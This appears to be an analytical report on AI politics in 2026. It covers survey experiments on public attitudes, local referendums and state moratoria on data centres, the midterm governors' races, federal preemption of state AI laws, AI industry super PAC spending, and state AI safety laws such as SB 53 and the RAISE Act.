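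Americans also became more worried about AI's effect on the environment in the year to September 2026, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). A candidate who opposes a data centre therefore risks little in either party, but one who campaigns on testing AI models would first have to persuade voters to care about the issue.

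### What happens when politicians talk about AI

A politician could try to make AI more salient by campaigning on it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such campaigning by surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They divided respondents at random into four groups. Three read a statement by a fictitious politician, and the fourth read nothing.

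The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Everyone then answered questions about policy and could support one of three real petitions on the website Change.org, which took the same three positions.

In the group that read nothing, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows, in percentage points, how each statement changed the last two figures.

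| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, only the optimistic and balanced statements about AI made people less willing to sign. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what the leader of a backlash would say, increased demand for intervention the most and did not clearly reduce willingness to sign. The researchers therefore generalise too far when they conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise, and that this helps explain why parties have avoided the subject. A politician who campaigned against AI might win agreement without losing activists, though the experiment gives no evidence that they would gain any.

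They also found that the statements reduced polarisation, because people who read the optimistic or balanced one and still wanted to sign were more likely to choose the balanced petition. But polarisation increased among people who were over 65, were not in work or education, disliked technology, or had occupations highly exposed to AI. Comparing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance, but a backlash would probably draw on several of these groups.

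The fictitious politician had no party, so the experiment could not test the kind of elite cue that divided Americans over abortion.

Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. The link came at the end of the survey, which may have put some people off, but signing a petition is a fairly small commitment. Surveys that ask people whether they would protest or change their vote over AI probably greatly overstate how many would do so.

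When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected their policy preferences. A real campaign would repeat its message for months, so this result is better evidence about single speeches than about campaigns.

### AI compared with offshoring

Offshoring, or moving jobs abroad, provoked a strong political reaction in many rich countries. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked whether AI might do the same. They ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Participants judged scenarios in which either offshoring or generative AI changed employment and prices.

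Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, and this preference was clearest among American Democrats. In every scenario, respondents were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in employment. If that holds outside the experiment, cheaper goods and services could soften the reaction to lost jobs. However, survey respondents see the price and the job losses side by side. Outside a survey, workers notice immediately when they lose a job, while customers may never connect a slightly lower bill with AI.

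Battiston and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Borwein and co-authors that had a similar result. Promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. This is consistent with the signs of misplaced blame in the research on industrial robots.

Borwein et al. are less reassuring about political division. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI, then used latent class analysis to group people with similar answers. A significant portion believed that AI would harm consumers and replace workers instead of complementing their skills. People who held these beliefs were more likely to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. The beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit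 the division.

This appears to contradict Lundgren and Tallberg, who found no link between ideology and support for regulation, and Battiston and colleagues, whose statements mostly brought people closer together. The results probably differ mainly because the studies measured different things. People on the left and right can agree that AI needs rules while disagreeing about who will lose from it and whether the government should slow it down or retrain workers. A bill on safety testing could start with support from both parties and lose it once the debate turned to jobs.

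Magistro and colleagues' finding that Democrats were the most enthusiastic about AI may also be out of date. It matches the years when Democrats were less worried about AI than Republicans. Democrats have since become as concerned as Republicans, and by 2026 they trusted AI companies less than Republicans did. If the parties can change places within about three years, a party's current position on AI is a poor guide to its position when the next law is debated.

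### Work, status and the threat from AI

Battiston and colleagues' participants seemed to worry more about jobs in general than about their own. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found something similar, using a larger set of questions about what people get from work besides pay. It surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026. Jacobs is a researcher at Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the study.

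Attitudes to AI varied a good deal between the four countries. Only 14 per cent of Britons expected ordinary citizens to benefit from AI's economic effects. Danes were the least afraid of losing their own jobs to AI, perhaps because Denmark supports unemployed people generously. In India, 27 per cent of respondents named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade, but the Indian sample was mostly urban graduates in office jobs.

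Jacobs asked people how important various features of work were to them and classified 6,224 of them by what they valued most. A third worked mainly for purpose, learning or contributing to society, 26 per cent for pay and benefits, 23 per cent for the company of others, and 17 per cent for status. The proportions were similar across income levels, and among office and manual workers. A simple formula sums up the theory behind the study:

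income needed to leave a job = current pay + the value of everything else the job provides

If the formula is right, replacing lost wages will not fully compensate people who value their work for other reasons. Jacobs tested this by asking people how large a guaranteed income they would need to quit their jobs. Most would quit for their full salary or less, but a fifth would not quit even for 120 per cent of it. The median income needed was 80 per cent of salary for people motivated by purpose, compared with 70 per cent for those motivated by pay.

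People motivated by status wanted only 60 per cent, the least of any group. Jacobs had predicted the opposite. More than half of them said they would keep doing paid work or start a business, so they may have seen the money as a way to raise their status. A worker replaced by a machine does not have that choice, and might feel the loss of status much more.

Jacobs then compared people's views of AI with their politics and found that, in all four groups, people who thought AI was likely to take over their own job were less negative about its effect on their country's politics. Many of them expected AI to create work in their industry. Among people motivated by status who expected AI to replace their job, 54 per cent thought it would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23 per cent among those motivated by pay.

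The results changed when Jacobs used the harm people expected to jobs across their whole industry. People who expected such harm were more negative about AI's effect on politics, and the link was stronger among those who valued work for purpose, company or status rather than pay. In Britain, people who expected this harm were also more likely to believe that the political and economic system was "rigged".

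This is fairly weak support for the idea that people react to losing more than income. The prediction held only with Jacobs's second measure of threat, and the result with the first went in the opposite direction. Someone who dislikes AI in general may also answer every question about it negatively, which would create part of the link. Respondents took the survey only once, so it can't show whether fear of AI changes people's politics or their politics change how they see AI. People's values may also depend on their jobs, since those in dull work have less reason to say they do it for fulfilment.

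Jacobs's respondents who thought AI would probably replace them were no more likely to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party, whatever they valued about work. This is consistent with Inglese's finding that British graduates exposed to AI had not moved towards Reform UK. But most of Jacobs's respondents still had jobs and were guessing about the next ten years, whereas the studies of industrial robots looked at actual votes in places where robots were already in use.

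## Data centres and the 2026 United States elections

People in several dozen US towns and counties voted on data centres in 2026, though there was no national vote on AI. A data centre is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. AI companies need many of them because training a model can keep thousands of specialised chips running together for months, and answering users' questions takes additional computing. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* cites the Congressional Research Service, which found that demand for computing power, particularly for AI, has driven construction of the largest, warehouse-sized sites.

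Laws usually classify data centres by how much electricity they can draw. One megawatt is enough for about 800 American homes on average. Elon Musk's two data centres near Memphis have a combined capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### From zoning disputes to statewide pauses

The disputes in 2025 were mostly about single sites. In September, the council of Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a data centre. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that residents worried about noise, water, electricity bills, traffic and the town's character.

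Opponents soon organised in much of the country. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 groups in 24 states in an early report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Fortune (2026) reports that the tracker's count rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Some of that increase may come from more thorough searching, but opponents were clearly organising while many of the buildings were still being planned.

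On 7 April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 2,710 to 1,371 that the city must get their approval before it creates a large tax incremental district. In such a district, future property-tax revenue helps pay for development. The rule covers only future projects, not the data centre that Vantage was already planning there with President Trump's backing. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, quotes a campaigner who hoped other towns would copy the rule.

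Later that month Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature voted, with almost unanimous support from Democrats, to stop permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

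Mills would have signed the moratorium bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a former paper mill in Jay, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The mill had provided about 22 per cent of the town's tax base, and the project's developers promised at least 100 permanent jobs. On the same day, she signed a law that excluded data centres from the state's business tax incentives.

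In June, 86 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a complete ban on data centres. A developer had proposed one less than 500 feet from the nearest home that would have used three times as much electricity as the city of 60,000 people. Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers* reports that the developer had already withdrawn and the council had passed a ban, which the vote made harder to repeal. Nobody ran a formal campaign against the measure.

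On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a data centre moratorium, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on sites of 20 megawatts or more, but Hochul's order covers only those of 50 megawatts or more. The order will last until state officials finish a review of data centres' environmental effects. It also exempts local permits, routine state approvals and any application that was complete before it took effect, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

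Texas followed three weeks later. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called the state "the epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026 he told the state's electricity regulator and grid operator to approve no more data centres until they had audited every project waiting for a grid connection. In September he also stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to data centres. According to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026), politicians in at least 15 states had introduced or considered moratoria or similar restrictions.

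### The local votes of 3 November

Voters backed the side favouring restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on election day. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the contests by type.

| Measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits or statements of opposition that voters approved** | **27** | |
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
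| Partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Voter approval for large developments | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| **Measures favouring development that voters rejected** | **13** | |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
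| Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Ohio |
| Data centres as a permitted use of a site | 1 | Nevada |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| **Limits that voters rejected** | **1** | North Dakota |

Counts differ, probably because there is no agreed list of data centre measures. Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) cites another tracker that had 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late on election night.

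Harwood was the only place to vote against a limit. Its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a rule that would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved large projects. The rule would not have affected the data centre the council had already allowed. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the mayor, who opposed the rule, denied that the result was simply a vote on data centres, while residents who had pushed for the rule blamed its defeat on the campaign against it. The mayor's caution should apply to the other contests too, since someone can vote against rezoning one field without opposing data centres in general.

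Voters had also favoured restrictions in six earlier measures in 2026. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, describes four more that were due in December. Voters sided with the industry on the first two. Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, reports that on 1 December voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that Serverfarm was already building. The vote was on financing, and rejecting the bonds would not directly have stopped construction.

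On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centres that would draw 25 megawatts or more. Counting Clarksville's two measures, the side favouring restrictions has won 46 of 49 contests so far this year.

### Why 40 out of 41 is a poor guide to national opinion

Most of these places voted because people there had already organised. *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026) reports that opponents in Clarksville became active only after developers cleared trees at the site, and that they collected 425 signatures for each referendum. A town that welcomes a data centre, or has never heard from a developer, has little reason to hold a vote.

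Some places with organised opposition to data centres never held a vote. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. Campaigners in Joplin, in the same state, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that residents were challenging, so there was nothing to vote on.

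The 41 contests were also concentrated in a few places. Ohio held 21 of them, including four in the town of Wilmington. None took place in Virginia or Texas, the two states with the most data centres, or in Georgia or Arizona, where companies are building many more. Nine of the 41 contests were non-binding.

Polls give a better idea of how large the majority is. In August 2026 the University of Texas asked 1,200 registered voters about building a data centre in their community. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, reports that 57 per cent were opposed, including 41 per cent strongly, and that 30 per cent were in favour. If people without an opinion stay at home, that division gives opponents about two thirds of the vote:

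57 ÷ (57 + 30) ≈ 66%

Opponents got the same share in Port Washington. With an average lead that large, they would win most local contests even if a third of voters everywhere supported data centres. A solid majority against data centres could therefore explain the 40 victories without near-universal hostility.

### The governors' races and capacity in 2028

Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) cites Data Center Watch's finding that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and that 12 supported bans or moratoria.

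Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, had promised an immediate moratorium on new permits until the legislature passed a set of protections. These would require developers to hire licensed union workers, stop using non-disclosure agreements and prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water. She also wanted to abolish developers' subsidies. Both candidates had committed to some kind of pause, but Hinojosa's would be harder to end because ending it requires new laws. Democrats won the Texas House but not the Senate, so Republicans can block those laws, but doing so might prolong a moratorium that many of them dislike.

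The governors-elect of Ohio and Georgia also favour restrictions but had not decided what form these should take. Democrats won in Arizona as well. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that Ohio, Georgia and Arizona rank just behind Texas in new data-centre capacity, and that nearly two thirds of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028 could face delays. Texas alone accounts for 41 per cent of that 2028 capacity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

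The figure of two thirds seems to be the share of capacity located in the affected states. If so, it is the most that could be delayed, not a forecast. A pause of six months would not remove two thirds of the year's new capacity. If openings are spread evenly over 2028, it would push about half of the affected capacity into 2029:

share of the year's openings pushed into 2029 = share affected × length of delay in years

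If two thirds is affected, the result is 0.67 × 0.5, or about a third. If only Texas is affected, it is 0.41 × 0.5, or about a fifth. Either would be a large disruption, but most of the capacity would still arrive. Most data centres due in 2027 are already under construction, and Curi reports that most political analysts do not expect Democrats to block building permanently.

The length of the Texas pause matters more than the number of states that copy it. Curi says a hold of more than six months is long enough to cause extended delays. If Abbott's pause continues until the legislative session ends in mid-2027, it will have lasted about ten months.

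### What has been delayed, moved or cancelled

By early December nobody appeared to have published a reliable count of projects delayed since the election, which is unsurprising because the new governors had not yet taken office. Most of the known delays came from orders issued in the summer.

In Texas, the grid operator postponed a review from which large projects should have learned their status in August. The Texas Tribune reports that the state will audit up to 300 projects, most of them data centres, but that policy watchers doubt the audits will do much to curb growth. In *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects the order to disrupt projects already under way. The firm advises companies on such disputes, so it has some reason to stress the disruption.

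A few projects have been dropped. Monterey Park's developer withdrew in March. In July, according to the San Antonio Current, Governor Abbott announced that another developer had abandoned a data centre near Cedar Creek Lake, south-east of Dallas, because it did not meet his standards. Abbott is running for re-election, and the developer may have had other reasons.

The national totals are much larger and much less certain. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figure for all of 2025 as $156 billion.

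These totals combine delayed and cancelled projects. In the tracker's earlier count of $64 billion, only $18 billion, or 28 per cent, was for blocked projects. If the same proportion held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the rest. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* describes the whole amount in its headline as successfully blocked. The totals also count the full value of each project, so even a short delay to a $10 billion site could add $10 billion. Data Center Watch sells reports about opposition to data centres, so it has an interest in the subject seeming important.

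Some data centres will probably move instead of disappearing. After Monterey Park's vote, its campaigners turned their attention to nearby industrial cities that were planning faster permits and tax incentives to attract data centres. Two of these cities, Industry and Vernon, have about 300 residents each. Most of the protest comes from surrounding neighbourhoods, where people cannot vote on what those cities allow.

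Local restrictions can also be short-lived. The Texas Tribune reports that Hill County, apparently the first in Texas to pass a moratorium, replaced it with a checklist for developers. Nearly half of the state's planned data centres would be outside city limits, where counties have little power to regulate building.

### How much did data centres affect the state races?

Brad Carson, who co-founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called the results an "AI earthquake". The available polling doesn't support that description of the governors' races. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm run by Brent Buchanan, found after the election that only 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote, which put it last on the list. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies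 and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. It is common for an opinion to be widely held but matter little to how people vote.

The 1 per cent figure may understate the influence of data centres. Candidates often blamed them for high electricity prices, and a voter who agreed would probably have named the cost of living as the reason for their vote. Campaigns also spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. The campaigns presumably thought the subject would win votes, though the spending is not evidence that it did.

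Another explanation is that voters were rejecting President Trump, and candidates who opposed data centres benefited because most of them were Democrats. Democrats gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, while Republicans had not made a net gain in any chamber when Bonatesta counted. A swing that broad would have helped Democratic candidates for governor whatever their views on data centres. Trump is also one of the industry's most prominent supporters, so some people may have turned against both together.

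This explanation doesn't fit the local votes. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that restricted data centres. Republican politicians had also joined the opposition to data centres. According to Argus Media, the Texas agriculture commissioner Sid Miller, whom Trump had endorsed, called for a temporary statewide moratorium. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium at first but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won.

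It is hard to tell how much data centres contributed to Abbott's defeat. He had already paused approvals, so Texans who cared only about stopping data centres had less reason to replace him. Hinojosa may have won some votes by promising to go further, but the national swing is a simpler explanation for most of her support. The local results are strong evidence that people oppose data centres near their homes, while the governors' races mainly show that candidates saw no advantage in defending data centres.

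California's vote on a billionaire tax is another reason not to treat the election as a general revolt against the technology industry. Proposition 40, which would have imposed a 5 per cent tax on fortunes above $1 billion, was heading for defeat the morning after the election. Technology leaders had funded a large campaign against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom and other prominent Democrats also opposed it. The tax was not about AI, so the result is weak evidence of how Californians see the technology. But it suggests that a well-funded campaign can overcome hostility to the industry's richest people. Data-centre developers did not attempt such a campaign in Monterey Park.

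### Bills, water and noise, or AI itself?

Opponents mostly talk about local effects. Data Center Watch's early summary lists electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space as common themes. Clayton Tucker, who won the race to succeed Miller, said ranchers everywhere he went were worried about water. Few of the complaints in Harwood or Monterey Park were about what the computers would be used for.

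The rules also appear to target physical development more than AI. Bonatesta explains that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Hollis's moratorium would cover data centres as small as 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house and far too small for training advanced AI. New York's order exempts the Empire AI consortium, a university research project, even though its computers exist specifically to run AI.

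Residents' stated objections to data centres are weaker evidence of their motives than they appear. Towns have power over land and buildings but not over software, so a resident who fears losing a job to AI can ask the zoning board to refuse a data centre but not to regulate chatbots. Complaints about noise are also more likely to succeed at a planning hearing than complaints about the future of work.

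In focus groups, Buchanan heard participants describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would increase surveillance. Hearing that data centres also run satellite navigation and Netflix did little to persuade some of them, since those services already worked. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, found that voters were less angry about any particular use of AI than about losing control over a fast-changing world. Young union members in Michigan told him they feared for their careers.

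NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supported New York's moratorium, complained about water, pollution and electricity bills. It also said that data centres "threaten our jobs" and provide few benefits to working people.

Persily thinks people's anxieties about AI affected how they saw data centres, but he warns against dismissing their concerns about bills and water as irrational. That seems right. People may put up with noise from a hospital because they value what it does, and they have less patience with a building whose purpose they distrust. Distrust of AI would then increase opposition to data centres even when people don't give it as a reason.

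Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with the 57 per cent of Texans who opposed a data centre. The mention of AI could explain the difference, but so could the state, the date or other differences in wording. Researchers could measure the effect by describing the same building to all respondents, with the same noise and the same effect on bills, and telling half that it would run AI and half that it would store hospital records.

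The evidence so far suggests that people oppose data centres mainly because of local costs, and that distrust of AI adds to the opposition. Developers could reduce those costs by paying for their own electricity and water. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. Such promises are less likely to satisfy people who see no need for the data centres.

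## The contest over AI safety law

Towns can refuse a data centre, but they cannot make a company test an AI model before releasing it. In the United States, that power belongs to Congress and the states, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Much of the American dispute has therefore been about preemption, or whether federal law should override state rules. Overriding them without replacing them would leave developers with very few duties specific to AI.

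### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, with no Democratic support. The bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Some members had not noticed the ban, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, who said later that she would have voted no if she had known about it.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, tried to save it through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who opposed it.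 The deal would have shortened the ban from ten years to five and exempted some state laws.

The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz also voted to remove it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Once the deal had failed, the ban was going to fail too, and its supporters gained nothing by voting for it. Blackburn wanted states to be able to protect children until Congress did. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Neither was talking about severe harm from advanced AI. The vote is weak evidence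 of what an angry public can do, because much of the pressure came from state officials defending their own powers and data centres had not yet become a national issue.

### Preemption after 2025

In November 2025 Republicans in Congress tried again to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed as well, and in December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

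In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed declaring in a policy statement that federal rules already override conflicting parts of state laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, objects that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws.

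Federal pressure may still have weakened one law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notifying people. EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already postponed the original law.

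Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed federal safety rules in return for limits on state ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, their first draft, in June 2026, would have required developers to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would also have restricted state laws for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about advanced AI. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

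In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would make large developers publish their plans for managing risk, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a cabinet secretary could also restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would bar states from adding new duties for developers in the same areas, but states could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

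Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but the full House had not voted on any of them. The Democrats then won the House. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would remain in force.

This is the clearest sign so far that the election strengthened a proposal on AI safety. The election result may have had little to do with AI, though, because hardly any voters said the subject drove their vote. A Democratic majority elected over the cost of living would have had the same reasons to protect state laws.

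### The House vote in campaign advertisements

On 29 October 2026, five days before the election, Axios reported that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together was spending $4 million on advertisements against four House Republicans who had voted for the 2025 budget bill, from Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) adds that the group had commissioned polls in the four districts. In those polls, voters were more worried about attempts to block state AI laws than about data centres, and they trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable.

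The advertisements treated a vote for a very large budget bill as a vote to block AI rules. This was accurate but incomplete, because the four Republicans had never voted on the ban separately. Gold (2026) reports in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together also spent $2.5 million against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Both were among the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban.

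Husted and Marshall lost. Curi reports that Democrats also unseated Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania, and calls AI scepticism a winning strategy in swing districts. The results alone cannot support that claim, because the House advertisements started very late, Republicans were losing seats across the country, and nobody appears to have compared these districts with similar ones where the advertisements did not run. The advertisements do show that a Democratic group thought preemption, until recently a subject for specialists, was worth several million dollars.

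### Money from the AI industry

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts the super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The two main networks are Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard, and Public First, which campaigns for stricter rules and gets much of its support from Anthropic. According to Sataua, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the same amount jointly with his wife. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1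 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The table shows some of the most closely watched contests.

| Contest | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1m against Alex Bores | About $15m for Bores | Micah Lasher (D) |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
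| Florida 25th district | $0.26m for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.86m for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
| Montana 1st district | $0.59m for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| Colorado 8th district | None listed | $0.6m against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $0.27m for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts |

The South Carolina figure includes spending by a separate group that supports data centres.

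The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two fifths of it on the New York primary. Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost even though his allies outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The industry gained little from his defeat, because the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than AI. The networks did not divide strictly by party. In Florida's 25th district, the group that wants stricter AI rules supported the Republican, and the group that wants lighter ones supported the Democrat.

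After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Sledge reports that observers attribute the retreat to public hostility, which is plausible, since Andrews mocked her opponent as "Data Center Darline". The retreat may also be routine strategy. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how such groups give fairly small sums to near-certain winners to earn their loyalty, and such winners are easiest to find in safe seats. So hostility to AI may have made the industry's support embarrassing in close races without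 reducing its access to Congress.

### Laws against severe harm

The main American laws against severe harm come from California, New York and Illinois, all of which have Democratic governors and legislatures. The table sorts these and other recent measures by the harm they address.

| Harm | Measure | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | California SB 53 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
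| Severe harm | New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| Severe harm | Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | In force from January 2027 |
| Severe harm | White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026 | Voluntary |
| Harm to children | California SB 243 | Safeguards for companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
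| Sexual images | EU ban on "nudification" apps | No AI systems for undressing people in pictures | Applies since December 2026 |

These American laws are disclosure laws with some checking, and none makes a company get permission before it releases a model. Earlier proposals were stricter. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required large developers to test their models and be able to shut them down. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor.

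New York's law also became milder. The state Senate passed it in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1, with many Republicans in favor. That version banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The final law dropped this ban, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million.

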